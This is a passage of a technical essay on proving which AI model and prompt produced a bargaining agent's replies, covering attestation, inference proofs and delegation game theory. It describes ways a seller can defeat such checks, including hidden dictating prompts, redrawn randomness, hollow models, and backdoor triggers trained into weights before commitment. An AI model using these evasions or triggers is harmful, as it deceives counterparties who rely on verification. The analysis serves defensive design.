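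The prototype can give Anthropic evidence if an intruder or dishonest employee swaps the model or edits its replies. Anthropic has an advantage over outsiders because it holds the weights and can see the full input. But the roadmap describes no evidence that a customer could check, so a customer who doubts Anthropic would still have to take its word for the result. Similarly, if a seller ran such a check on the bargaining agent, the buyer would have to take the seller's word that it had passed. An independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's systems could confirm that the check works as described, and customers would then rely on the evaluator.

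## What does a valid proof leave uncovered?

A valid proof shows that the committed weights produce a particular reply from a particular input. The buyer still doesn't know who wrote the input, what happened to the reply afterwards, or what kind of model the weights make up. Hidden instructions are the largest gap, because the seller can use them to lower the agent's floor from 80 to 50 without changing the weights.

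### Three claims about a hidden prompt

Divide the input into a system prompt p, which the seller writes, and the messages u, which the buyer can see. The seller could then prove any of three claims:

- Visible prompt: the buyer sees p and u, and y = F(W, p, u, r).
- Some prompt: the buyer sees only u, and the seller knows some p for which y = F(W, p, u, r).
- Committed prompt: the buyer sees u and a commitment P that the seller published earlier, and the seller knows a p that matches P and for which y = F(W, p, u, r).

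The buyer learns almost nothing from the some-prompt claim. The seller can write as p, "Answer the next message with exactly these words: No, I cannot go below 80." Any competent model will comply, so the committed weights do produce the reply and the proof is valid. For the next buyer, the seller can change the dictated words to "Yes, 50 is fine." A person could write every reply this way and have the model repeat it. The weights and their hash stay the same, so attestation of the weights would succeed too. Deriving r from the buyer's nonce doesn't help, because hardly any other words are likely under this prompt.

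Solberg's system and Lim and Yong's system both prove the visible-prompt claim. In Solberg's, the client must receive the full token sequence, including any system prompt, and rejects a proof if the start of the sequence is hidden. The client also converts its own text into tokens, so the server cannot reword the message undetected before it reaches the model.

This may suit the seller in the running case, who wants buyers to know about the floor. But the prompt may also contain things the seller would rather keep private, such as how to answer a low offer or that the item is worth 20 to the seller. Revealing only part of the prompt could mislead buyers. The seller could hash the prompt sentence by sentence in a Merkle tree and reveal only "Refuse any price below 80." This would prove that the sentence is in the prompt, but the next one might be "Ignore this rule if the buyer is about to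 leave."

With the committed-prompt claim, the buyer learns that the same prompt produced every reply that verifies against P, so the seller cannot change the prompt unnoticed. The prompt's contents stay secret from the buyer, but an auditor can read it in confidence, test the agent with it and publish P alongside the results. The seller must also announce a single P, because a seller who had published ten commitments in advance could pick a different prompt for each buyer.

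### Fixing the prompt in advance

With attestation, the seller can put the system prompt, or a hash of it, in the configuration that the CPU measures at launch. The measured software must then refuse system prompts from any other source. Inference servers commonly accept a system prompt with each request, so a seller who relays the buyer's messages could otherwise add one.

The software could instead accept any prompt and identify it in each signed reply. The signed statement described earlier covered the whole input x, but a buyer who cannot see all of x has no way to recompute its hash. The software should therefore sign the commitment to the prompt separately from the visible messages:

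s = Sign(sk, H(C, P, u, y, n))

The buyer can compute this hash from known values and compare P with the one in the announcement.

Like other commitments to guessable data, P needs a salt. Without one, a buyer who knew all of the prompt except the floor could find the floor by trying each of the 81 whole-number prices from 20 to 100.

Song's FlashProve-Next builds the committed prompt into a proof. The provider publishes one identifier for the model, which is a hash of the commitments to the weights and the configuration. The configuration contains the hidden prompts, the templates that assemble the model's input, and the rules and secret key for choosing tokens. The provider pads the prompts to a fixed length to hide their real length. Each proof opens the whole configuration without revealing it to the verifier, and shows that the model's input follows from it.

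The templates matter because a model reads a single sequence of tokens, in which special markers separate the system's instructions from the user's words. In Song's design, only the template can create these markers, so text in a message or document cannot imitate them, and the provider cannot add an extra block of instructions. The same mechanism covers tool instructions and the setting for how much the model reasons before answering.

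Song's method checks only a sample of the model's arithmetic and tolerates some errors there, but it checks the prompt in full, so a provider that substitutes another prompt fails whichever steps are sampled. A provider could still weaken this protection with the cheat described in the previous section, erasing the model's internal record of the prompt after an early layer so that later layers no longer use the committed prompt.

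### When the prompt changes

If the measured configuration contains the prompt, changing the prompt changes the CPU's measurement. The seller has to restart the confidential virtual machine, and the buyer's software will reject the new measurement until someone reviews and accepts it. If the serving software instead includes P in each signed reply, the seller can change the prompt without restarting, and the buyer notices because P no longer matches.

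In Song's design, a new prompt requires a new configuration commitment with a fresh salt and leaves the weight commitments unchanged. This should be quick, but the current prototype also has to repeat a one-time proof that the commitment is well formed, which took about an hour on a consumer GPU for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Song leaves a shorter proof for such updates to later work.

The update gives the model a new public identifier. Song designed the accompanying certificate to have the same size whether the weights or only the configuration changed. This protects the provider's secrets, but the buyer can't tell whether the seller corrected a spelling mistake in the greeting or retrained the agent. Separate public commitments to the weights and the prompt would show which had changed.

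An auditor also has to test the agent again whenever the prompt changes. To make this rare, the seller should leave details that change daily, such as the date or stock levels, out of the prompt and supply them in a field the buyer can see. The buyer should also insist on the same P from the first offer to the last. Otherwise the seller could keep to the announced floor while the buyer makes a low offer, then change the prompt once the buyer seems ready to leave.

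### Memory and earlier turns

The software around the model supplies the earlier turns again as part of the input for each reply, so the seller's server could leave out the turn in which the agent offered 82, or insert one in which the buyer agreed to pay 90. A buyer who sees the entire input can compare it with their own record.

Part of the history may be hidden, however, such as private reasoning that the model writes on one turn and reads on the next. Song covers this with a chain of hashes called anchors. Each anchor is a hash of the model's identifier, the session, the turn number, the previous anchor, the request, the visible reply, the hidden history and a random number. The proof for the next turn opens the latest anchor and shows that the same hidden history entered the model's input.

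The provider could still continue from an older anchor, ignoring any later turns, or continue one conversation in two different ways. Song's client can detect this only if it keeps the latest anchor it has verified and checks that the next turn builds on it.

Attestation can cover the conversation history if the measured software stores all of it and includes it in what it signs. The seller cannot edit the history while it stays in protected memory. If the software saves it to the seller's disk between sessions, encryption prevents edits, but the seller can still replace it with an older copy. The buyer could detect this by keeping a hash of the latest state.

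Song's chain covers one session at a time. An agent may keep notes from dealings with other people, such as "this buyer gave in at 78 last month". Those notes are another hidden input and need their own commitment, unless the measured software guarantees that the agent has no such memory.

### Documents and tool results

Agents often look things up while they work. They may search a price list, query a stock database or ask another program whether anyone else has made an offer. Attestation and proofs can both show what text came back and that the model received it as input, but neither can show that the text is true.

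Song lists the truth of tool results as something FlashProve-Next does not protect. Suppose the agent reads in the seller's database that another buyer has offered 95, and it rejects an offer of 85. Every check passes even if the other buyer does not exist, because the announced model did read that text and respond to it. The proof does commit the provider to each result before the random checks, so the provider cannot alter it later. If the customer's own software runs the tool, the customer can see the result, because it reaches the model through the customer's next message.

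The usual remedy for doubtful data is a signature from its source. If a stock exchange signs its prices, the measured software can check the signature before the model reads them, or the proof can cover that check. The seller could also run a tool in its own attested environment. That works for a calculator or a search through a fixed collection of documents, since the environment can measure both the program and the documents. But attestation can't verify a claim about another buyer's offer unless that buyer signs it.

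A hidden document can also act as a hidden prompt. Even though the system prompt matches P, the model may obey a search result that reads "Reply that you cannot go below 80." Song's rule about markers prevents the document from being passed off as a system instruction, but a model may also follow instructions in ordinary text. The committed-prompt claim therefore means little unless the buyer can see the rest of the input or knows where it came from.

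### Randomness and repeated attempts

Solberg's seed, derived from the buyer's nonce n, prevents the seller from rerunning the agent until it refuses:

r = H(n, C, H(x), policy)

The decoding policy sets the temperature, the maximum length of the reply and the tokens that end it. A further hash of r and the token's position gives the random number for each token.

The seller could still decline to answer until a nonce gives a convenient result. If the agent rejects an offer of 85 in one run out of 20, the seller would need 20 nonces on average to get a rejection. Solberg suggests that clients count how often a server fails to answer the same prompt, or release the nonce only after the server has committed to answering.

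The seed also depends on x, so a seller who controls part of the input can get a new seed after seeing the nonce each time they add a space to a document or reword a tool result. Sixty such variations would produce at least one refusal about 95% of the time. The buyer would see the altered text but might have no reason to suspect it. The seller should therefore fix their part of the input and the decoding policy before the buyer reveals the nonce. A tool result that arrives during the reply cannot be fixed in advance, so the buyer must rely on a signature from the result's source.

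FlashProve-Next mixes a secret committed key with one nonce from the client and another from the server. The server's nonce stops clients from learning about the model's internal scores by repeating their own nonce. But it also lets the provider redraw the randomness, which Song excludes from the guarantee. Solberg's rule is therefore safer for a bargaining agent.

Some servers also restrict which tokens the model may choose, usually so that the reply fits a format another program can read. If "No" is the only permitted word, the model will write "No". Song computes the permitted tokens from a public description of the format and checks that every token is permitted. Solberg's policy has no such restriction, so a proof would fail if the seller imposed one. With attestation, the buyer has to look for such a restriction in the source code and settings.

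A seller can still choose which proofs to show. Fifty proofs that its agent refused offers of 70 may make the agent look firm, but the seller could have left out ten conversations in which the agent accepted. A numbered public log of all conversations would reveal the omissions, but it would also reveal how much business the seller does, which is why Song avoids counters that customers can see.

### Cut replies, filters and replays

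Solberg's stopping rule requires a reply to end either with a designated token or at the maximum length, so the buyer has to check the maximum. If the seller set it to about six tokens, the reply "No, not at that price, though I could take 82" would be cut off after "price" and still satisfy the rule. With attestation, the measured software can sign the whole reply along with the reason it ended.

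Replies can also stop for reasons outside the model. Song allows an empty reply in three cases, each of which the provider must declare publicly: the token allowance runs out before the first token, a separate filter blocks the request, or the customer cancels. If the customer cancels partway through a reply, they state how much text arrived and the provider proves only that part.

Filters are harder to cover. Many services run a second, smaller model that blocks or replaces unsuitable text. If such a filter changes the agent's reply, the new text no longer matches the proof, so the buyer can tell that something is wrong. If the filter blocks the buyer's message before the agent reads it, there is no reply to prove. A seller could discard an offer of 85 that the agent would have accepted, then blame the filter. Song suggests giving any additional model its own commitment, including one that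 summarises the agent's reasoning for display. The provider would then also have to prove what that model did.

Attestation handles filters more easily, because the filter can run inside the same measured software as the agent. The signed statement should include the agent's original reply or a note that the filter changed it. Otherwise the buyer may mistake the filter's standard refusal for the agent's decision.

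Including the buyer's nonce in a proof prevents replay of old replies, as it does in a signed statement. Solberg points out that replay does no harm at temperature zero, because the same input always gives the same reply.

### The same weights may still be bad weights

A commitment shows only that the weights are the same, so an agent that misunderstands every third message passes verification as reliably as a good one. Ticong notes that businesses that buy access to a model must still evaluate its accuracy, safety and suitability separately.

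However, the seller can prove how the committed agent performed on a test. An auditor could choose 1,000 offers after the seller publishes C and P, and the seller could prove the agent's reply to each. FlashProve takes 9.3 seconds of GPU time per request, so the 1,000 proofs would take about 2.6 GPU-hours, provided each conversation fits within FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens. The buyer could then rely on the results without trusting the auditor's account, but would still have to judge whether the test resembled a real negotiation.

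### Large models that do little work

Some customers judge a model by its number of weights, and a provider with closed weights can exaggerate that number without failing a proof. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that committed weights can fill a large public architecture but need only a small model's computation, because parts of the large model pass their input along unchanged or repeat earlier work. The provider can therefore run the small model for its customers and produce a valid proof for the large architecture when one of them asks.

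The proof is still sound, because the seller cannot change the weights after committing to them, and the large model with those weights would give the same reply. The proof shows that the reply follows from the weights and input, but not how much computation the seller did to produce it. Song similarly describes FlashProve-Next as proof that the provider holds a correct record of the computation, whichever machine produced it. Gong and colleagues found that public descriptions often leave out this limit. For example, glossaries from the cryptocurrency companies Ledger and CoinGecko suggest that such a proof confirms the model's size.

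Gong and colleagues tested the idea with zkGPT's proof procedure. They ran a model with 6 layers, each 512 numbers wide, but declared one with 12 layers, each 1,024 wide. The proofs passed and the output quality did not change. A model that actually had the declared size took 2.4 times as long as the smaller one to read a prompt and 3.1 times as long to generate text. Proving took about the same time for both. These were tiny models with 64-token prompts, but the argument is algebraic and does not depend on scale.

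The result applies only when the architecture is public and the weights are closed. If the weights are open, anyone can inspect them and see that much of the model is idle. The result also does not apply if a trusted party ties the commitment to a known reference model. Song's design avoids the issue because it keeps the architecture secret and so gives only an upper limit on the model's size.

The paper's reviewers doubted that providers have much reason to cheat like this. Customers often judge a service by the quality of its replies, so they might notice if the real model were far smaller than the declared one, and if it were only slightly smaller, the provider would save little. The saving also depends on how often customers ask for proofs. Suppose proving a reply takes 50 times as much computing as generating it with the declared model, and the hollow model needs only a third as much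 computing to generate a reply. The provider then saves about 1% of its total computing if it proves every reply, and about 44% if it proves one in a hundred.

Gong and colleagues discuss three remedies and consider none of them complete:

- The provider could prove that the weights are not mostly zeros. This would slow proving, and a cheating provider could probably find other weights that pass the extra test and still need little work.
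- An auditor could set difficult tasks, or switch off parts of the model to see whether its replies get worse. This makes cheating riskier but gives no guarantee.
- The provider could run the model on attested hardware, which brings back the need to trust a chip maker.

Attestation would mainly remove the provider's saving from serving a small model in place of a large one. If the measured software runs every layer of the declared architecture, the provider pays for the large model's computation, but the customer still gets the small model's replies. A customer who cares about quality therefore still needs to test the replies. The buyer in the running example can ignore this problem, because a small agent that refuses every price below 80 keeps the seller's promise as well as a large one.

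### Behaviour trained in before the commitment

The buyer has more reason to worry about an agent trained to behave differently in special circumstances. Suppose the seller trains the agent to refuse any price below 80, but to accept 50 if the input contains a certain phrase. If the seller does this before publishing C, the commitment covers the exception too. Every later proof and attestation will pass, including those for replies in which the agent accepts 50.

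Tests are unlikely to find such a trigger. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^16 four-word phrases, so an auditor who tried a million random ones would almost certainly miss it. Publishing the weights lets more people look, but reading a model's weights does not reliably show what will set off unusual behaviour. Song states that verifiable inference cannot address hidden behaviour in the original weights.

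Limits on the input can still make a trigger harder to use, because the seller has to get the phrase into the conversation at the right moment. The seller can't do that if the buyer writes every new message and the seller's part of the input was final before the negotiation began. But if the agent reads tool results during the negotiation, the trigger could be something as ordinary as a stock count of 17, which the buyer would see without recognising it as a signal.

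Some exceptions need no signal from the seller. An agent could hold firm on the first two offers, then accept 50 after the buyer has refused three times. An auditor who tested only single messages would miss this, so the tests should include long negotiations with stubborn buyers.

Song also cites research in which someone tampered with a model so that otherwise harmless rounding differences between software versions changed its outputs. Such a model could behave well on the auditor's machine and differently on the seller's. The auditor should therefore test replies produced with the same software and hardware as the buyer's replies. Using an integer version of the model removes this risk.

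### Coverage of each gap

The table assumes closed weights and a seller who controls everything outside the attested software or the proof.

| Gap | Covered by attestation? | Covered by a proof? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt | Yes, if the measured configuration or each signed reply includes its hash | Yes, if the proof opens an earlier commitment to it | Publish the prompt, or commit to it and let an auditor read it |
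| Earlier turns and memory | Yes, if the software signs the full history | Yes, with a chain of anchors | The buyer keeps the latest anchor or hash |
| Documents and tool results | Only what the model read, not whether it is true | Only what the model read, not whether it is true | Signatures from the source of the data |
| Adapters | Yes, if the measured software cannot load any | Yes, if F has no step for them | Review the software or the definition of F |
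| Restricted choice of tokens | Yes, if the source code and settings rule it out | Yes, if the proof covers the rule for choosing tokens | Allow only restrictions that the buyer can see |
| Randomness and repeated attempts | Yes, if the software uses the buyer's nonce and answers it once | Yes in Solberg's system; FlashProve-Next lets the provider redraw | Finalise the seller's input before the buyer reveals the nonce, and count failures to answer |
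| Selective display of evidence | No | No | A numbered public log, at some cost in privacy |
| Replies cut short | Yes, if the software signs the complete reply | Yes, if the proof includes a stopping rule | Check the maximum length |
| Filters before or after the model | Yes, if they run in the measured software | Only with a separate commitment and proof | Report every block or change |
| Replay of old replies | Yes, with a fresh nonce | Yes, with a fresh nonce | The buyer chooses the nonce |
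| Exaggerated model size | Shows which computation ran, not whether it was useful | No | Open weights, a known reference model or tests of quality |
| Quality and safety | No | Only the results of a chosen test | Tests whose replies verify against C and P |
| Behaviour trained in before the commitment | No | No | Long and varied tests, and limits on what the seller can add to the input |

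## What does a counterparty learn from a delegate whose replies are attested?

A buyer who can verify the agent's weights and prompt, and rely on an audit of the two together, learns how the agent will answer an offer. The buyer still can't tell whether a refusal is final, because the seller may have another way to accept the offer. Both questions matter when the buyer decides how much to offer.

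### A single offer

Suppose the buyer makes one offer, the agent accepts or refuses it, and the negotiation ends. A sale at price p gives the seller p − 20 and the buyer 100 − p, while a refusal gives both nothing. Economists call this an ultimatum game. A seller who answered in person would accept 21, since a gain of 1 is better than no sale. The buyer can foresee this and offers 21, for a gain of 79. This outcome is the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning each party's plan is the best available at every point the game could reach, including those it never reaches.

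If only the agent can answer, and it refuses anything below 80, the buyer offers 80. An unsure buyer has to weigh these two cases. Let q be the probability that the floor is still 80, and suppose that otherwise the seller has lowered it to 21. An offer of 80 always succeeds and gains the buyer 20. An offer of 21 gains 79, but only if the seller has lowered the floor. The buyer should therefore offer 80 only if

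20 ≥ 79 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be about 75% or more. A floor of 50 would need only 37% confidence and a floor of 95 would need 94%, so a seller who demands more needs stronger evidence.

Evidence that covers only the weights leaves the seller no better off than no evidence, because after an offer of 21 the seller could still secretly prompt the agent to accept. The buyer can foresee this too, so it offers 21.

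If the evidence also covers the prompt, and the seller had to fix the prompt before seeing the offer, the seller can no longer respond this way. A buyer who knows from an audit that the agent refuses anything below 80 will offer 80. But if no independent party has tested the agent, the buyer knows that its instructions are fixed but not what they are. Economists studied this situation long before AI agents existed, using human delegates whose contracts outsiders could not read.

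### Contracts that everyone can see

The idea that a delegate can make a threat believable goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's work in 1956 and 1960. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of a player who commits to a strategy by irreversibly instructing an agent to play it for them.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when all players use delegates and the contracts are common knowledge, every Pareto-optimal outcome can become the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium. Common knowledge means that everyone knows the terms and knows that the others know them. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can improve on it without making someone else worse off. In the running case, a sale at any price from 20 to 100 is Pareto optimal, so the price could be 80 or 30, depending on the contracts the two sides choose. Gerratana and Koçkesen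 (2009) add in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts* that results of this kind assume that nobody can renegotiate the contracts.

Publishing commitments to the weights and the prompt, along with a public audit, comes close to creating common knowledge, because both sides can check the same values. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists trusted hardware as a commitment device, alongside reputation, delegation and contracts.

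### Contracts that the other side cannot see

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract can still commit a delegate when the other side cannot see the contract. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Katz found that with hidden contracts, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are the same with or without delegates if two conditions hold. Everyone must know that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent, and the principal and agent must have the same preferences over income and effort.

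When these conditions fail, terms meant to motivate the agent or share risk may also commit the agent. Cai and Cont (2004) studied a related case, in which a seller gives an intermediary a minimum price and pays commission above it, and found that incentives and commitment are substitutes. An AI agent needs no commission and bears no risk, so a seller who uses one probably gains little from Katz's exception.

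Katz's result does not settle the running case. Even without a delegate, it is a Nash equilibrium for the buyer to offer 80 and the seller to refuse anything less, because once the buyer offers 80, the seller never has to refuse. But the refusal isn't believable, since a seller who did receive a low offer would accept it. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) showed that even a hidden contract can make the refusal believable.

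In their example, one player proposes how to split $6, offering the responder either $1 or $5. The responder can hire a delegate under a tough contract, which rewards refusing the low offer, or a weak one, which rewards accepting either offer. The proposer can see that a delegate is answering but cannot see the contract. A proposer who puts the chance of a tough contract at 80% or more makes the high offer, by the same kind of calculation as the buyer's. In one equilibrium, this belief is correct and the responder gains by delegating. In another, the proposer would expect any delegate to have a weak contract, so the responder does not hire one.

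Koçkesen and Ok consider the equilibrium with delegation more reasonable because hiring costs money, so a responder who hires someone has presumably chosen the contract that makes it worthwhile. Their argument assumes that hiring is cheap relative to the gain and that the contract can't change once the game begins. The argument is weaker for AI agents, because a seller may deploy one just to save work, so the buyer learns little about the floor from seeing one.

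Experiments also give a seller reason to let an auditor read the prompt. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) found that a responder who used a delegate under a hidden contract received a smaller share, because proposers thought the delegate would be more willing to accept a poor offer. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports that in the same experiment, delegates with visible incentives helped whichever side sent them. The seller in the running case is the responder, so an agent whose prompt is committed but unread could do worse than the seller would in person.

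*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) showed that hidden delegation can help even when players could act for themselves. The benefit depends on whether the principal gives the delegate incentives or instructions, whether the game repeats, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. Occasional proofs of which model replied would affect that likelihood.

Without evidence, the buyer cannot be sure that a delegate is making the decision. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which proposers could make a decision themselves while claiming to have left it to a third person, and they made significant use of this option. A seller can do the same by typing refusals by hand and presenting them as the agent's.

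### Contracts that the parties can change in secret

A delegate's contract no longer commits the seller if the seller can rewrite it after the offer arrives. Suppose the buyer offers 50 and the contract calls for a refusal. The seller and the delegate can then change the contract, accept the offer and share a gain of 30. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that if contracts can cover every outcome and the parties can renegotiate freely, only the subgame-perfect outcome remains. That outcome is a price of 21 in the running case, whether or not the buyer saw the original contract.

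Some commitment can survive if the parties cannot renegotiate so easily. In one of Gerratana and Koçkesen's examples, the responder has a contract with a third party that makes refusing a low offer as attractive as accepting it. After a low offer, the responder would like to change the contract, but the third party cannot see the offer, assumes it was high, and rejects any change that would cost it money. The same approach fails in another game they examine, so the result depends on the payoffs.

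Delay can also help a delegate's commitment survive renegotiation. In Bester and Sákovics's *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, a seller's intermediary can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate the intermediary's contract with the seller. The time this takes preserves part of the commitment, and the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough.

An AI agent creates neither obstacle by itself. The seller can read the offer and change the agent's prompt in seconds, without the agent's consent. A public rule that new versions take effect only after a week's notice would add the kind of delay Bester and Sákovics describe.

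Gerratana and Koçkesen also summarise a 1995 model by Caillaud, Jullien and Picard in which a principal publicly announces a contract and can then secretly change it, much as the seller could. Both sides act simultaneously. Whether the announcement has any value depends on how each side's best move changes with the other's, and on whether one side's action helps or harms the other.

### Detecting a change and preventing one

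Commitments to the weights and the prompt expose such changes but do not stop them. After the agent refuses 50, the seller can publish a new version with a lower floor, send an acceptance without a proof, or call the buyer and agree to 50 personally. The seller can also let the unchanged agent sell at 80 and pay the buyer 30 for some trivial favour, which makes the real price 50.

The buyer would notice any of these but has no reason to object, since buying at 50 still leaves the buyer with a gain of 50. The floor is a threat against the buyer, so the buyer benefits when the seller abandons it. A buyer who expects the seller to abandon the floor will offer little from the start, even with perfect evidence about the agent.

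Detection is more useful for promises. If the seller promises that the agent will keep the buyer's budget secret, breaking the promise harms the buyer, so the buyer has good reason to check each reply and stop talking as soon as one fails verification.

Detection can also help with threats if later buyers learn that the seller gave in. The seller gains 30 today by accepting 50, but loses 59 if one later buyer hears of it and offers 21 instead of 80. A side payment avoids this loss as long as it stays private.

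### A signing key that only the agent can use

A stronger design removes the seller's other ways to accept. The measured software creates a second signing key inside the confidential virtual machine, and the sale takes effect only with this key's signature. Before the negotiation, the seller hands the item to an escrow agent or places it under a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases assets when certain conditions hold. Either way, the item is released only with a signature from that key, so a seller who then agrees by telephone to sell at 50 cannot deliver the item.

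The measured software can also enforce the floor by signing only sales at 80 or above, whatever the model writes. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes a commercial service, Turnkey, that keeps keys in a trusted execution environment and checks a policy before each signature. For a simple price floor, this check is more reliable than the model. The buyer can have someone read the rule and no longer needs to know how the weights behave below 80. Evidence about the weights still matters for terms that are hard to write as a rule, such as handling a damage complaint fairly.

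*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) extends this idea to every action an agent takes. The agent must prove that each action satisfies the contract's clauses, and a separate checker blocks any action without a valid proof. When the agent proves that it has met the contract's goal, the checker releases the escrow without anyone's approval. The parties rely on the checker and its isolation, so it does not matter which model the agent uses.

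The buyer still has to know what the attested code does. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that proving some code is safe does not show that the agent is running it. For secret code, the survey suggests that a language model inside a trusted environment could inspect the code and issue an assessment tied to the code's hash.

The design also depends on these conditions:

- The hardware keeps the key secret. A seller who extracts it can sign a sale at any price.
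- Nobody has a backup of the key, and a software update cannot pass it to a program that the seller has chosen.
- The escrow really controls the item. If it returns the item after a month, the seller can wait a month and then sell at 50.
- The seller does not make side payments. A key cannot prevent a rebate after a sale at 80, although the buyer would have to trust the seller to pay it.

Many designs for AI agents' wallets deliberately break the second or third condition. In *AESP* (2026), each agent's key derives from its human owner's master key, so an owner who has the master key could derive the agent's key again. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends emergency revocation and human approval for large transactions. These features protect an owner from a faulty or hijacked agent, but a seller who can take the item back can also sell below the floor. An emergency stop that froze the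 item for six months would limit the damage from a hijacked agent without letting the seller accept 50 this week.

Dividing the signing power makes a stolen key less useful. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) describes agents on the NEAR blockchain that need signatures from several independent trusted environments, so one compromised environment cannot approve a transaction alone. The buyer gains little from this if the seller has physical access to all the machines.

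### When the evidence arrives

The buyer has to choose an offer before the agent replies to it. Attestation can inform that choice because it describes the machine that will reply. Within seconds, the buyer can check that the environment holds the announced weights, the audited prompt and the signing key.

Some agent-to-agent designs begin with such a check. In *InterSAGE* (2026), the protected software around each agent signs a fresh nonce and verifies the other's signature, and the session expires when the agent stops. A signed nonce shows who has the key but not what the agent will do. Omega, described in *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), therefore adds to each message a commitment to the agent's full configuration, including its base model, adapters and tools.

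A seller can produce a proof of inference only for a reply that already exists, and doing so may take minutes. From proofs of earlier test replies, the buyer can learn how the agent the seller committed to behaves, but not whether the seller will use that agent to answer the next offer. A later proof can only support a penalty if the seller doesn't use it.

Suppose the seller leaves a deposit with a third party and forfeits it after any sale that lacks a valid proof. The seller gains 30 by bypassing the agent and accepting 50, so the deposit must exceed 30 if discovery is certain, or 300 if the chance of discovery is one in ten. The buyer also gains from such a sale and may help to hide it. If the forfeited deposit went to the buyer, the buyer could purchase at 50 and then claim it, so the seller would have reason to refuse. The seller would lose that reason if the buyer could first sign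 a binding waiver of the claim.

The parties would not need a penalty if an escrow released the item only after receiving a valid proof that the committed agent, with its committed prompt, accepted the buyer's actual offer. This would prevent the seller from selling by telephone and would not require a secret key inside a chip, though the sale would take a few minutes longer.

### Promises made inside trusted environments

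*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted environments to make an investor's promise to an inventor credible. The investor won't pay for an idea before seeing it, but could then use it without paying. In the paper's model, unless the investor can credibly promise not to do this, the inventor reveals nothing and the investor doesn't invest.

In their solution, each side sends an AI agent into a trusted environment. The investor's agent receives a budget and the inventor's agent receives the idea. The agents discuss the idea and bargain over a price. If both accept, the environment releases the idea and the payment together. If either declines, the environment deletes everything.

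Suppose the idea is worth 100 with investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. In the model, the inventor and investor split the extra 60 equally, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30. Stephenson and colleagues prove that full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome and that both sides prefer it to no deal. The theorem assumes that each agent perfectly pursues its principal's interests and that the idea's value is low enough for the environment to protect.

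To set that limit, they divide the secret among environments run by different providers, so that k of them must collude to steal it. If p is the chance of detecting each breach, the highest value they consider safe is

k × penalty × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k

With three colluders, a 50% chance of detection and a penalty of $1 million, the formula gives a limit of $21 million. It counts the theft as detected if at least one breach is discovered. But the paper's preceding inequality uses p^k, the chance of detecting every breach, which would give a limit of only about $430,000. How well valuable secrets are protected therefore depends heavily on how detection works.

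The model also allows for agents that make mistakes. The investor still gained on average with payment errors of up to 0.4, on a scale where the most valuable idea is worth 1 and with the inventor taking 60% of the value. A budget cap raised this limit to 0.6. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that real hardware is not fully secure and recommend extra protection against physical access.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) generalises the promise to delete an idea into a promise to forget any chosen information. In its model, a player can forget once, and the other players can see it happen. A buyer of information could inspect it and forget it after declining to pay. A bargainer could forget earlier offers, which would remove the reputation for toughness that sometimes prolongs negotiations. The results are theoretical and require that no hidden copy survives. Schlegel and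 Sun also note that commitments to source code are weaker when the other side cannot fully inspect the code or when someone can modify it afterwards.

### Who gains from a verified agent

The inventor and the investor both gain from a promise that makes their deal possible. The seller's price floor of 80 mainly shifts money from the buyer to the seller, since a sale creates a total gain of 80 at any price. The floor raises the seller's share of that gain from 1 to 60 and lowers the buyer's from 79 to 20.

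A floor can also prevent sales when the seller does not know what the item is worth to the buyer. Suppose this value is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100. A verified floor of 80 leads to a sale a quarter of the time and gives the seller an average gain of 15. The seller's best floor is 60, which leads to a sale half the time and gives an average gain of 20. Buyers then gain 10 on average, so the total average gain is 30. Without commitment, nearly every buyer would get the item for about 20, and the total would be about 40.

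In experiments, people use this power less than theory predicts. Chlaß and Miettinen had pairs divide 12 euros, with the proposer receiving 2 and the responder nothing if they failed to agree. In theory, a responder who could commit to a minimum before the offer would demand 10, but responders typically demanded about half of the 12 euros. Chlaß and Miettinen attribute this partly to reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity. A company that sets its agent's minimum to maximise profit might not show the same restraint.

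If both sides commit, they may miss a deal that would benefit both. In theory, the buyer in the running case gains nothing by committing, because it makes the only offer and can wait to see the seller's floor. But a buyer who sends one agent to many sellers might fix its budget in advance. Stephenson and colleagues consider a similar tactic and note that a tight budget can win a lower price from some sellers but rules out deals with others. In their setting, the seller can respond by revealing less of the idea.

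When Chlaß and Miettinen let both sides commit at the same time, demands clustered around an equal split, and the two sides realised almost all the possible gains in later rounds. Agents have no such focal point if the seller has set a floor of 80 and the buyer a limit of 50. If their principals can step in, they can still agree on 65. If only the agents' keys can complete the sale, the principals lose the full gain of 80 from trading. A floor that expires would let them try again, but a patient buyer who knew the expiry date could wait for it.
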